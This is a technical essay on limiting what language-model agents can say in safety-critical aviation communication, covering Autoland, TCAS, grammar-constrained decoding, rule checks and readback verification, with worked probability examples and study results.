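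That emergency happened on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure on a flight from Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with controllers, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). Autoland flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely.

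The automated radio calls announced "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle's *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*. Buffalo River Aviation, which operates the aircraft, later said that neither pilot had been incapacitated. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* also gave incapacitation as the cause at first, then added an update explaining that the crew had chosen to leave the system on.

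The message was clear but wrong. It probably did little harm, since controllers would have kept other aircraft out of the way in either case. Rescuers, however, might have expected two unconscious pilots. "Emergency automatic landing" would have been true whether or not the pilots were conscious. When a machine can't observe the cause of a problem, a fixed message is safer if it reports only what the machine is doing.

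Autoland broadcasts its plans but doesn't take spoken instructions, so controllers have to fit other traffic around it. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that Buffalo River thanked airport staff and Denver controllers for their help. One successful landing and a message of thanks don't show how difficult controllers found the job, or how they would manage at a busier airport.

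### Why a language model is different

TCAS chooses among 16 kinds of command using a few measurements, mainly distance, altitude and how fast each is changing. Its rules are explicit, so engineers can test them on very many cases. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* describes Lincoln Laboratory's tests on more than eight million simulated encounters derived from real American radar tracks. Some included a pilot who ignored the command. If a fault never appeared in eight million independent encounters, engineers could be 95% confident that it affected fewer than about one in 2.7 million encounters of the same kind.

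That assurance doesn't extend to encounters that the simulation leaves out or includes too rarely. Version 7.0 entered service with its reversal fault, and eight more cases appeared in Europe in the five years after Überlingen. But once investigators understood the fault, they could describe the exact geometry that caused it. Engineers changed the rule and tested the new version on encounters of that type.

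ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, is a little closer to machine learning. Its designers specified a statistical model of how aircraft move and assigned penalties to outcomes such as unnecessary alerts and reversals, rather than writing a rule for each situation. A computer then calculated the best action for each situation and stored the results in a table. The objectives are written down, and the finished table is fixed. European authorities approved the version for large aircraft in March 2025.

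Engineers could restrict a language model to the same 16 commands, and its messages would sound identical. If they also gave it only the measurements that TCAS uses and tested it on the same eight million encounters, the results would be as reliable a guide to its error rate in similar encounters as they are for TCAS. But there would be little reason to use a language model for a job that a table already does well.

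A language model is attractive because it can use much more information, such as radio conversations, weather reports and the crew's questions. No simulation can cover all the combinations of these. The model may have learned to rely on some detail that nobody specified, such as a controller's turn of phrase, which happened to match the right answer throughout the tests. Limiting its output to "climb" or "descend" would not reveal this. When engineers found a wrong command, they would usually have no single rule to correct, and retraining the model could change its behaviour in other situations.

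Pilots train to obey a TCAS command such as "climb, climb" even when a controller disagrees. TCAS has this authority because it does one narrow job with logic that engineers can examine. Pilots might obey an AI agent that used the same phrases in the same way, even if it didn't meet that standard, so designers should keep those phrases out of the agent's vocabulary.

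## Making a language model produce only permitted messages

Designers can confine a language model to a list of messages in three ways. The weakest is to tell the model the rules or train it on messages that follow them. Constrained decoding is stronger because software blocks every token that would break the rules. The strictest is to let the model choose only a message number and its values, such as a call sign and an altitude, while ordinary code writes the sentence.

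### Telling or training the model

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that instructions and training change how likely each token is but leave every token possible. A model told to use only approved phrases will therefore occasionally, or often, use others. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked open models (those that anyone can download and run) to answer in one of four set formats. With instructions alone, 55.7% of the answers had a valid format. When software also blocked invalid tokens, the figure rose to 92.2%. The remaining answers presumably ran out of space before they were complete, since blocking keeps a correct ending possible but doesn't guarantee that the model will reach it.

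Training has similar limits. Liu, Zou and Aw (2024), in *An NLP-Focused Pilot Training Agent for Safe and Efficient Aviation Communication*, trained Llama2-7b on about 14,000 sequences of controllers' instructions from one airport to generate practice material for pilots. The model learned the style well, but on one radio channel only 68% of its headings fell within the range controllers normally used there, and on the best channel 90% did. Altimeter settings, which vary much less, were always in range. Llama2-7b is small and old, and a newer model would probably do better, but training would still not rule out a bad heading.

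### A grammar for altitude instructions

To block wrong tokens, software needs an exact description of the right messages. A grammar provides one. For altitude instructions in the United States, where pilots switch from feet to flight levels at 18,000 feet, a small grammar might be:

```
message = callsign, order, level  |  callsign, "unable"
order   = "climb and maintain"  |  "descend and maintain"
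level   = thousands, "thousand", [hundreds, "hundred"]
        | "flight level", digit, digit, digit
```

A comma means "followed by", a vertical bar separates alternatives, and square brackets mark an optional part. "Thousands" stands for a number from one to seventeen, "hundreds" for a digit from one to nine, and "digit" for any digit. The orders use the American phrase "and maintain" to avoid the word "to". The crew near Kuala Lumpur misheard "two" as "to".

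The grammar excludes "go up a bit", but it accepts "flight level niner niner niner", which is 99,900 feet.

Writing a grammar for a whole phraseology is much harder, even with an official handbook to work from. In *An Error-Resistant Linguistic Protocol for Air Traffic Control*, Cushing describes a 1989 attempt with a group of students. They built NASA a simulator of a data link, a system that sends controllers' messages to the cockpit as text. The user composed a message by clicking on words, and a parser (a program that tests whether a sentence fits a grammar) checked the result. The simulator sent legal messages to a second computer and kept illegal ones on the screen with an alert.

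Cushing's team took its grammar from the FAA's handbook for controllers and found the handbook's syntax "often ambiguous", although controllers used it every day. The pattern for bird warnings required both a species and a size, which would give something like "flock of geese small birds". One low-altitude alert included an item to give "if known", but it was unclear what had to be known or what the controller should say otherwise. To approve a request, the controller had to name the "requested operation", but the handbook gave no wording for it. Another pattern used "proceed" for directions that, according to a note beside it, were only suggestions, so the team proposed "suggest proceed" instead.

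Experienced controllers can work around faults like these, but a parser needs a rule for each one. A hospital or an army that turns its procedures into a grammar for an AI agent should expect similar gaps. Some will raise policy questions, such as whether a message is an order or advice, that programmers shouldn't settle alone.

The simulator also had gaps. It accepted any string of digits after "heading" because the team had not yet written a range check. Its parser also skipped words it didn't recognise instead of rejecting the sentence. This did little harm because users could only click on listed words. If a writer had been free to type anything, the parser might have ignored an unlisted "not" and approved a sentence that meant the opposite of what it had checked.

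Cushing planned to make the parser check each word as the user entered it, instead of waiting for the finished message. Constrained decoding does the same for a language model.

### Blocking forbidden tokens

At each step, a parser reads the message so far and returns the tokens that could come next, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 1. Let p(t) be the model's probability for token t, and let m(t) be 1 if the token is permitted and 0 if it isn't. The new probability is:

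p'(t) = p(t)m(t) / Σ p(u)m(u)

The sum runs over every token u that the model knows.

Suppose an agent must start its message with CLIMB, DESCEND or UNABLE, each of which is one token.

| First token | Model's probability | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.09 = 0.56 |
| DESCEND | 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.09 = 0.33 |
| UNABLE | 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.09 = 0.11 |
| Forbidden free text | 0.91 | 0 |

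The agent will now most likely output "climb", and the operator will hear the same message as if the model had given that word a high probability, when it actually gave it a 1 in 20 chance. The operator can't tell from the message whether the model would otherwise have produced a warning that the altitude readings disagreed, which the crew needed to know, or just "I recommend a climb", in which case the crew lost nothing.

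Software can preserve some of this evidence. The fraction's denominator, here 0.09, is the share of probability that the model gave to permitted tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls this share the feasible mass and uses the logarithm of 1 divided by it to measure how far blocking distorts the model's choice. The distortion in the example is about 3.5 bits. It would be zero if the model had given all the probability to permitted tokens.

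The software has to calculate this share anyway, so an agent could record it with each message, or hold a message back when the share is very low. Designers would first need to learn what values are normal for their model. A model that usually answers in full sentences will give a low probability to any fixed opening, even when the message means the same as what the model would otherwise write.

### Choosing one word at a time

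Blocking checks only the next token and doesn't account for how likely the model is to complete the message that token begins. As a result, the agent can favour a message to which the model assigns a low probability as a whole.

Suppose the list contains only "climb immediately" and "descend immediately". The model is more likely to start with "climb" than "descend", but after "climb" it would nearly always add a condition that isn't on the list, such as "if you can see the other aircraft". If it starts with "descend", it is very likely to continue with "immediately".

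| | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first word | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability that "immediately" follows | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the whole message | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| After blocking word by word | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After choosing among whole permitted messages | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Both first words are permitted, so blocking does not change their probabilities. At the second step, only "immediately" is permitted, so its probability becomes 1 in both cases. The agent therefore says "climb immediately" 60% of the time. To preserve the relative probabilities the model assigns to the complete messages, the software should instead divide those probabilities, 0.06 and 0.36, by their sum, 0.42. The agent would then say "descend immediately" 86% of the time. Blocking reverses the preference because it removes the condition that made "climb" a likely first word.

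The effect can be larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 17 permitted strings of five digits, of which one starts with 0 and sixteen start with 1. A model with no preference should produce each string 1 time in 17, but with blocking it produces the string that starts with 0 half the time.

The simplest correction is to let the model write complete messages freely and discard any that aren't on the list. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes this method, called rejection sampling, as inefficient. In the "climb" example, it would discard 58% of the drafts, and the time needed to get a usable one would be unpredictable. Özgü and colleagues tested a more refined sampling method that ran up to 20 times slower than blocking. Their own method trains a small extra program to estimate how likely each token is to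 lead to a valid message. It took at most 1.25 times as long as blocking and, on average, brought the results four to five times closer to the correct probabilities. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with blocking switched on, so that it learns from the quality of whole messages.

An agent with a short list of messages may not need any of these. If it has 50 possible messages, software can calculate the model's probability for each complete message and compare them. This is impractical for long grammars with many values.

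### Letting ordinary code write the words

In the strictest arrangement, the model selects a message and supplies its values, and a few lines of code produce the sentence for the operator. The model might return "message 2, Fastair 345, 8000", which the code would turn into "Fastair 345, descend and maintain eight thousand". Similarly, TCAS logic selects a command, and the equipment plays the matching phrase.

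The wording can't change unexpectedly, because the model doesn't write it. The code can also fetch some values itself, such as an altimeter setting from the weather system, so the model can't invent them. When the phraseology changes, programmers edit a table and don't have to retrain the model.

If each message number is a single token, the model selects a complete message in one step, so the reversal in the "climb" example can't happen. It could still happen within a value that takes several tokens, such as an altitude. The 0.09 problem also remains, because the software may force the model to output a number when it would otherwise have generated an objection to all the permitted messages.

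Labels such as DESCEND are safer than bare numbers, because the model has learned what the word means and an engineer reading the log can see which message it chose. If message 2 is "descend and maintain" and message 3 is "climb and maintain", a model that outputs 3 instead of 2 reverses the instruction, and the output is still a permitted message.

### Whether format limits reduce accuracy

A model that has to answer in a set format might get more answers wrong. Most research on this has used JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange labelled values. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when answering in JSON than in free text. The software company .txt argued in a reply that year that the comparison was unfair. In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues proved that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no space to reason first, can solve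 only a limited class of problems.

Experiments in 2026 largely explained the disagreement. Lee and colleagues gave open models the same prompts with and without blocking, on problems in mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and blocking lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the loss therefore came from asking the model to reason and format at once. When the models answered freely and then formatted the answer in a second step, they did significantly better than with a single formatted answer in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in 2.

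Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) performed almost as well when asked to use a particular format. But GPT-5.4 nano scored very badly when software enforced any format other than JSON. Its mathematics score fell by 59 points with XML, another data format, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of working out the answer. Lee and colleagues think its training in structured output had concentrated on JSON. A grammar for radio phrases might cause the same problem, because it isn't JSON either. Designers could avoid this by having the model return a message label and values in JSON, but they should still test the model with the grammar they plan to use.

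Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models in *Constrained Decoding*. They found that, with the same prompt and expected format, blocking disallowed output matched or improved accuracy. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from ruling out impossible answers, for instance by allowing only four-letter answers when the correct one had to have four letters.

They also prove that blocking never makes a permitted answer less likely. Blocking divides the answer's probability by the feasible mass at each step, and this share is never greater than 1. If the correct answer is permitted, the model is therefore at least as likely to give it with blocking as without.

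Nguyen and colleagues state that the proof holds only if the correct answer is permitted. A general format such as JSON nearly always meets this condition, because the answer field can hold any text, but a closed vocabulary often doesn't. If the correct message was that the altitude readings disagreed, blocking unpermitted messages made it impossible for the crew to hear it.

Even when the condition holds, the result is less reassuring for an agent than for a model taking an exam, because blocking can improve accuracy while making dangerous messages more common. Suppose that "descend immediately" was correct in the two-word example. Blocking raised its probability from 0.36 to 0.40, as the proof requires, but it also raised the probability of the wrong order, "climb immediately", tenfold, from 0.06 to 0.60. Before blocking, the other 58% of drafts were forbidden text. On an exam, forbidden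 text and a wrong order both count as errors, so accuracy improved. In a cockpit, software could have stopped the forbidden text, but the crew would have acted on the wrong order.

Letting the model reason before the restriction applies reduces this danger, because the model has usually settled on an answer by then. Reddy and colleagues show this with the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81. When a model had to answer immediately in a fixed format, it gave 27, the value of 2x − 1, with a probability of 0.46. After writing an unrestricted draft, it gave the correct answer, 14, with near certainty. On a set of school mathematics problems, drafting first raised a very small model's score from 15.2% to 39.0%.

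A model can write the draft and the constrained message in a single response. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model reasons freely and then switches to the constrained format, which adds 5 to 20 tokens. When the switch came too early and cut the reasoning short, accuracy on school mathematics fell by more than 30%.

All this evidence comes from exam questions, mostly with small models, and none of it measures warnings to people. Still, it supports letting the agent reason without restriction where the operator can't hear it, and restricting only the message it sends.

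### Speed and coverage

Checking every token can slow a model much less than engineers used to fear. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, in which requiring JSON slowed two models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. The experimenters had predicted that it would at least halve the output speed.

Preparing a complex format can take 1 to 5 seconds, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), but the software does this only once for each format. This delay is harmless before a shift begins, but it would be far too long for an agent that needed a new format in the middle of an emergency.

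Current tools can't express every rule. *STAGE* (2026) tried 851 JSON formats with the constrained decoder XGrammar, which accepted 798 of them. The other 53 used features it didn't support, such as requiring one number to be a multiple of another. Altitudes need this kind of rule because controllers assign them in whole hundreds of feet. Designers can instead list the digits, as the small grammar above does, or leave the rule to a later check. *STAGE* also found that the grammar improved the structure of a model's output but not the values inside it.

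Reasoning takes much longer than blocking. The models in *STAGE* took about 4.5 milliseconds per token. At that rate, a 20-token warning takes less than a tenth of a second, but 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 4.5 seconds. In the TCAS example, that delay would reduce vertical separation by more than 110 feet. An agent that watches traffic continuously could do much of its reasoning before a conflict becomes urgent.

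### Nine models as air traffic controllers

Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested how well models can act as the controller in a real exchange. They transcribed the radio traffic of a Cessna on a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay, gave each model the pilot's 36 transmissions one at a time, and had it reply to each. The study used instructions alone, without constrained decoding, so it tests the weakest of the three methods.

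Six of the models were open: Qwen2.5 in three sizes (7B, 14B and 32B), Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mixtral-8x7B. The other three were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models now exist, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so the scores don't show the best that AI can do today.

The researchers compared each reply with the real controller's using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.31. This is low, but a reply can use different words and still be right, so another model, GPT-5.5, also rated a selection of the replies from 1 to 5. On average, the replies scored about 4.1 for both call sign use and brevity, but only 2.1 for correctness. GPT-5.4 scored highest for correctness, at 2.86.

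A human expert who rated 180 of the replies gave higher scores, with 3.79 for correctness where GPT-5.5 gave 2.89, but also found correctness to be the weakest point. The expert could see GPT-5.5's scores, which probably brought the two sets of ratings closer.

Each model was tested both with and without a complete transcript of another flight as an example. The transcript made the replies of eight of the nine models more similar to the real controller's, but it had no clear effect on their judged quality. One reply by Gemma-2-9B shows how imitating the example can go wrong. The pilot, still in the air, announced a "full stop" landing, and the model answered "taxi to the run-up via zulu". In the example transcript, a controller gave the same instruction to an aircraft on the ground at a different airport.

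Stricter instructions didn't help either. Researchers wrote five prompts, ranging from a short description of the job to a long list of rules with set replies. The three lightest prompts each scored about 0.24 on ROUGE-L when the models had the example. With the strictest prompt, the score fell to 0.16, and the models often answered just "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction. Each "Roger" stayed in the conversation history and made the next one more likely. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's, the score rose to 0.22.

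Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that too many restrictions make a model's replies noncommittal. The content of the rules may also have contributed, since the strictest prompt prescribed "Roger" alone as the reply to more than a dozen kinds of call. An agent with a closed vocabulary could have the same problem if its list includes a reply that fits almost any message.

The test was also unfair to the models because they had only the pilot's words, while the real controller could see radar, weather and other aircraft. No phraseology could supply that missing information. When given real transmissions full of wind and pressure readings, the models began to include such readings in their own replies, with made-up numbers. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping current models out of direct control and connecting future ones to live data.

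### Rule checks before sending

Ordinary code with access to live data can check a message against the situation before the agent sends it. Suppose Fastair 345 is flying level at 9,000 feet and radar shows another aircraft just ahead at 7,000.

| Draft message to Fastair 345 | Result |
|---|---|
| "Go down to eight thousand" | Fails the grammar |
| "Climb and maintain flight level niner niner niner" | Fits the grammar, but fails the range check |
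| "Climb and maintain eight thousand" | In range, but the aircraft is already higher |
| "Descend and maintain seven thousand" | In range, but another aircraft is there |
| "Descend and maintain eight thousand" | Passes every check |

Code like this can guarantee that a message has the right form, contains only values in range, and doesn't contradict the system's data. A check that the aircraft was on the ground would have stopped Gemma's taxi instruction, even though its phraseology was correct.

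The last message in the table may still be wrong, for example if the crew needed to turn or had asked to climb out of icing. The rules exclude certain mistakes that somebody anticipated, but they usually still allow many unhelpful messages. They also miss any error in data that both the message and the check rely on.

Designers could instead build the rules about the situation into the grammar, so that after "climb" the model could produce only levels above 9,000 feet. This would prevent the contradiction in the table's third row, but it could also hide a mistake. Suppose the model should order a descent to 8,000 feet but writes "climb" by mistake. A check after the draft would reject "climb and maintain eight thousand" and reveal the error. If the grammar blocks "eight", the model has to produce another number, perhaps ten, and the agent sends a valid order to climb to 10,000 feet. Rules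 about the situation are therefore usually safer as a separate check, with the rules about wording built into the grammar.

The software also needs to limit how many times the model can redraft a message. If it keeps asking for new drafts until one passes, it will accept whatever message the rules fail to exclude and ignore the contradictions it found in earlier drafts. A failed check is evidence that the model has misunderstood the situation, so it is also a reason to doubt the next draft.

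## Readback between a person and an AI agent

Readback can show whether an agent or its operator understood the other's message, which checks made before the message is sent can't do. The agent can restate the operator's order and wait for approval, or the operator can repeat the agent's message. A separate program can also follow the exchange and compare each message with its readback.

### When the agent restates an order

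Suppose an AI agent relays a controller's instructions to aircraft. The controller says "Descend Fastair 345 to eight thousand", but the agent's speech recogniser returns "Fastair 335". The wrong aircraft will descend if the agent acts at once, but if it first says "Descend Fastair 335 to eight thousand, confirm", the controller can hear the wrong digit and say no. Here the agent does the readback, as a pilot would, and the controller does the hearback.

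Designers of spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone booking lines, have long used two forms of readback. In explicit confirmation, the system asks a yes-or-no question and does nothing until the person answers. In implicit confirmation, it includes what it understood in its next remark ("Descending Fastair 335 to eight thousand. What speed?") and carries on unless the person objects. This saves time, but it treats silence as agreement, when the operator may just be busy. An operator who objects has to interrupt and explain the correction, which is harder for a machine to recognise than a plain "no".

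The possible harm from an error is a better guide to choosing between implicit and explicit confirmation than the recogniser's confidence score, which designers often use. Implicit confirmation is enough for an order that the operator can easily reverse, such as changing the scale of a map, but an order that moves an aircraft or delivers a drug needs an explicit yes. Relying on the confidence score is risky for numbers, because 335 is as plausible as 345 and the recogniser may give the wrong one a high score.

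In the earlier model, r is the chance that an error shows in the readback, and h is the chance that the sender then catches it. An agent can bring r close to 1 by restating every detail every time. Whether an error is caught then depends mostly on h. The operator's attention may fade after hundreds of correct restatements, which would lower h.

As in a readback between two people, the operator may notice a slip of the tongue but will approve a bad decision if the agent restates it correctly.

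### Turning an order into a formal command and back

An agent can repeat an order word for word and still have misunderstood it. Before software can act on an order, it has to turn the words into a formal command with fixed fields, and it may misinterpret them in that step. The agent should therefore restate the formal command rather than the operator's words.

Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2021), in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety*, describe a suitable notation for air traffic control, first defined by a group of European companies, research bodies and control agencies. An order to British Airways flight 2000A to "reduce one eight zero knots until DME four miles" becomes:

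```
BAW2000A REDUCE 180 kt UNTIL 4 NM DME
```

The fields hold the call sign, the type of command, the value, the unit and any condition. In this example, the condition is a distance from a radio beacon. The researchers use the notation to compare controllers' messages with pilots' readbacks, but an agent could also translate a command from the notation back into words for a person to approve.

An example from Iceland shows the kind of error that might catch. A controller told an aircraft "on conversion normal speed", meaning that the crew should change speed when they switched from Mach number to indicated airspeed, which could be twenty minutes later. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues report in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* that their software ignored "on conversion" until trials with controllers led them to add a rule. Until then, the formal command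 it produced had no condition, so the speed change would have applied immediately.

An agent that echoed "on conversion, normal speed" would have hidden the mistake by repeating the controller's own words. An agent that restated the command might have said "normal speed, starting now", and the controller could have objected to "now". The code that writes the restatement should fill every field, even those the command leaves empty, because people will probably notice a wrong condition more readily than a missing one.

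Ordinary code is safer than a language model for describing the command to the controller. If the command lacks a condition that the controller obviously intended, a model might add it to the description, and the controller would then approve a sentence that doesn't match what the software is about to do.

### When the person repeats the agent's message

An agent can also give the instruction. It might tell a pilot to descend to eight thousand, and the pilot repeats the instruction. If the pilot heard "eighteen thousand", the readback exposes the error, as it does between two people. The agent has an exact record of what it sent and isn't distracted by planning its next clearance during the reply, so h could be higher than a human controller's. But r now depends on the pilot, and the agent must ask again when the pilot answers only "roger".

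The agent also has to recognise the pilot's speech. It knows its own message without speech recognition, but controllers' messages are easier to recognise than pilots'. On recordings from Icelandic airspace, the software that Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues built extracted 92% of controllers' commands correctly but only 71% of pilots'. Pilots shorten their messages more, and their radio audio is worse.

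An operator can read the digits of an agent's message aloud from a screen without taking them in. Clicking "accept" is no better evidence of understanding than saying "roger". If the agent can read the altitude that the pilot has dialled into the autopilot, it should check that setting, much as TCAS checks how the aircraft responds.

### When the message was wrong from the start

All these checks compare one version of a message with another. To include messages that were wrong before anyone sent them, let q be the probability of a decision error, either in the operator's order or in the agent's advice. With p again the probability of a transmission error, the total probability of error is:

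q + (1 − q)p(1 − rh)

The factor (1 − q) prevents double counting, since a message that was already wrong counts as one error even if the receiver also mishears it.

This example assumes that 2% of messages are wrong when sent (q = 0.02) and uses the earlier values r = 0.9 and h = 0.6. All of these numbers are illustrative. The table shows errors per 10,000 messages on a noisy voice channel, where the receiver mishears 1% of messages, and on a clean text channel, where the receiver misreads 0.1%.

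| | Noisy voice (p = 0.01) | Clean text (p = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision errors | 200 | 200 |
| Transmission errors without readback | 98 | 9.8 |
| Transmission errors left after readback | 45 | 4.5 |
| Total without readback | 298 | 209.8 |
| Total with readback | 245 | 204.5 |
| Reduction in total error | 18% | 2.5% |

Readback removes the same share of transmission errors on both channels, but the text channel has few to remove. Even a perfect readback would leave 200 errors in each column.

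Suppose the operator also checks each message against information the agent did not supply, such as a separate radar display, and catches a quarter of the decision errors this way. That removes 50 errors per 10,000 messages, about as many as readback removes on the noisy channel and nearly ten times as many as it removes on the clean one. Readback on a clean text channel therefore helps little unless the operator also checks the message against independent information.

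Readback may sometimes prompt such a check. A pilot who has to say "descend to eight thousand" aloud gets a moment to remember that the mountains ahead reach nine thousand. The formula leaves this benefit out. Designers could encourage such checks by asking the person to read out something other than what they received. For example, a nurse who receives a drug dose from an agent could read out the patient's weight from the chart, and the agent could compare it with the weight it used in the calculation. Repeating the dose would only confirm that the nurse had received it. The agent must have taken its weight from a source other than the chart, because otherwise the two weights will match even if the chart is wrong.

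### A program that checks both sides

A third listener can compare a message with its readback without taking part in the exchange. The European research project HAAWAII, led by the German Aerospace Center, built a program that does this to help controllers notice pilots' errors. The project aimed to detect at least half of all readback errors, with no more than one in ten alarms being false.

Comparing the words alone does not work, because a pilot may answer "one eight zero knots" with "one eighty" or repeat the items in another order. In the recordings that Helmke and colleagues analysed in 2021, pilots left out a unit in 26% to 42% of their transmissions, depending on the airspace. The HAAWAII software therefore turns both transmissions into formal commands and compares those, ignoring differences that controllers routinely accept.

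In the planned design, a yellow light comes on as soon as the software finds a mismatch. It turns red if several seconds pass without a correction, and goes out if the controller corrects the pilot. Prescribed phrases help the software tell whether the controller has resolved the mismatch. In one of the project's examples, a pilot asks to fly direct to a point spelled alfa kilo india, and the controller clears the aircraft to alfa kilo charlie. The pilot reads back alfa kilo india, and the controller answers "roger". The controller may have deliberately changed the clearance or missed the difference. The software keeps the warning on, because a controller who meant to change the clearance should have said "recleared".

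Helmke and colleagues tested the finished software on 7.7 hours of speech between controllers and pilots in Icelandic airspace, recorded in the summer of 2020. The recordings contained 87 known readback errors, about half of them missing readbacks. To find out where the software went wrong, they also ran it on transcripts and formal commands that people had corrected.

| What the software worked from | Errors caught (of 87) | False alarms | False share of alarms |
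|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formal commands | 84 | 19 | 18% |
| Correct transcripts | 82 | 113 | 58% |
| Recordings, using rules | 72 | 163 | 69% |
| Recordings, using rules and a neural network | 71 | 145 | 67% |

In the last row, the neural network confirmed or rejected the readbacks that the rules had flagged as wrong. The project easily met its detection target but missed its target for false alarms. False alarms rose most, from 19 to 113, when the software had to interpret a correct transcript. Poor sound also increased them, but by less.

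The detection rate of 82% may be too high. The researchers found the 87 errors by searching automatically and then checking the candidates by hand, so the count excludes any errors the search missed. They also counted every departure from the rules as an error, including some that no controller would bother to correct. For instance, a pilot who reads back the wrong frequency may correct the mistake without help.

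In a separate trial, six controllers acted out 76 exchanges, 51 of which contained a deliberate error. The software caught 42 of the 51, again 82%, but raised only six false alarms, or 13% of all its alarms. The sound was cleaner and nobody left out a readback. But there were also far more errors to find, since two thirds of the readbacks were wrong, compared with about 4% in the real conversations.

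### Why most alarms can be false

A checker that rarely makes mistakes can still raise mostly false alarms if real errors are much rarer than its mistakes. Helmke and colleagues worked this out before building the software. They assumed that pilots read back 2% of instructions wrongly. They took the recognition rates for controllers from one of the best earlier projects and assumed somewhat worse rates for pilots.

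Out of 10,000 instructions, 200 then have a wrong readback. The software recognises both the instruction and the readback correctly 78% of the time, so it catches 156 of the errors. It misrecognises one or the other about 2.6% of the time, which raises a false alarm if the readback was correct. The 9,800 correct readbacks therefore produce 256 false alarms. Of the 412 alarms in total, 62% are false, close to the 67% the project later measured.

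Each correct readback has only a small chance of setting off a false alarm, but correct readbacks outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1. The researchers calculated that the software would have to misrecognise fewer than 0.2% of exchanges to reduce the share of false alarms to 10%. Catching more of the real errors would help much less, because more than half of the alarms would still be false even if the software caught all 200.

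Each false alarm distracts the controller from the traffic, and Helmke and colleagues expect controllers to start ignoring a system that raises too many. How many they will tolerate depends on how disruptive each alarm is. Controllers might accept a small yellow icon that is wrong two times out of three. But an agent that answers "negative, I say again" to the same readbacks would make pilots repeat correct replies, which would use up airtime and delay the manoeuvre.

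### Language models as checkers

Language models handle varied wording better than handwritten rules do, so researchers have begun to use them to check readbacks. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) presents a system that combines two models. A small classifier suggests whether a readback is correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard or not a readback at all. The software then looks up similar exchanges as examples. A larger language model, Qwen3-14B, uses these to work out what each speaker meant, compares the details and makes the final decision. If it finds an error, it writes an explanation, and fixed rules produce the corrected readback.

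SCOPE correctly labeled 91.05% of 1,140 exchanges based on Chinese air traffic. The language model helped most with incorrect readbacks, raising accuracy from 72% for the classifier alone to 91%. In one case, a controller ordered a right turn to heading 330 and the pilot read back "30". The classifier accepted the readback, but the language model detected the error.

These results are not comparable with HAAWAII's. SCOPE worked from transcripts typed by trained controllers, so it did not have to process noisy radio audio. Deng and colleagues also made the faulty readbacks by changing, removing or rewording parts of real, correct ones. Fewer than half of the test exchanges were correct readbacks, so the accuracy figure shows little about how many false alarms a controller would get in a day.

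Deng and colleagues also report that SCOPE corrected 96.63% of faulty readbacks, or 488 of 505. The 505 cases include 284 incorrect readbacks, although the test set had only 268. The total may therefore be the readbacks that SCOPE flagged, which would exclude any faulty ones it wrongly accepted.

A faster version, built on the smaller Qwen3-4B, took 3.17 seconds per exchange on average and was 88.07% accurate. Deng and colleagues think this could be quick enough, because in ICAO's model an aircraft takes 4.7 seconds on average to respond. But if the check starts when the pilot stops speaking, the controller has only about 1.5 seconds before the aircraft begins to respond. A warning then could shorten a wrong manoeuvre but would seldom prevent it.

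SCOPE needs a transcript, but some newer models take sound directly. In *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, Chung (2026) trained one of these, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, to transcribe radio traffic and mark the call signs, commands and values in the text. Its transcripts of real, Czech-accented traffic had a word error rate of 16.7%. Chung measured the marking with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses an item or marks one wrongly. The model scored 0.955 for call signs, but only 0.667 for commands and 0.674 for values.

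Chung blames the low scores mainly on inconsistent labels in the test data. One label includes the word "at" in "at one four knots", so the model lost credit for marking only "one four knots". Another gives the runway as "one four three", although runway numbers have at most two digits. The model marked "one four", which makes more sense, and lost credit again.

These examples are convincing, but they may not explain the whole shortfall. The model scored 0.976 for commands and 0.990 for values on its training data, and a fall that large can also mean that it had memorised that data. The model marked every item correctly in 21 of the 56 test samples, but 56 samples are too few to separate the two explanations. Wrong values matter most in readback checking, so relabelling the data to find out would be worthwhile.

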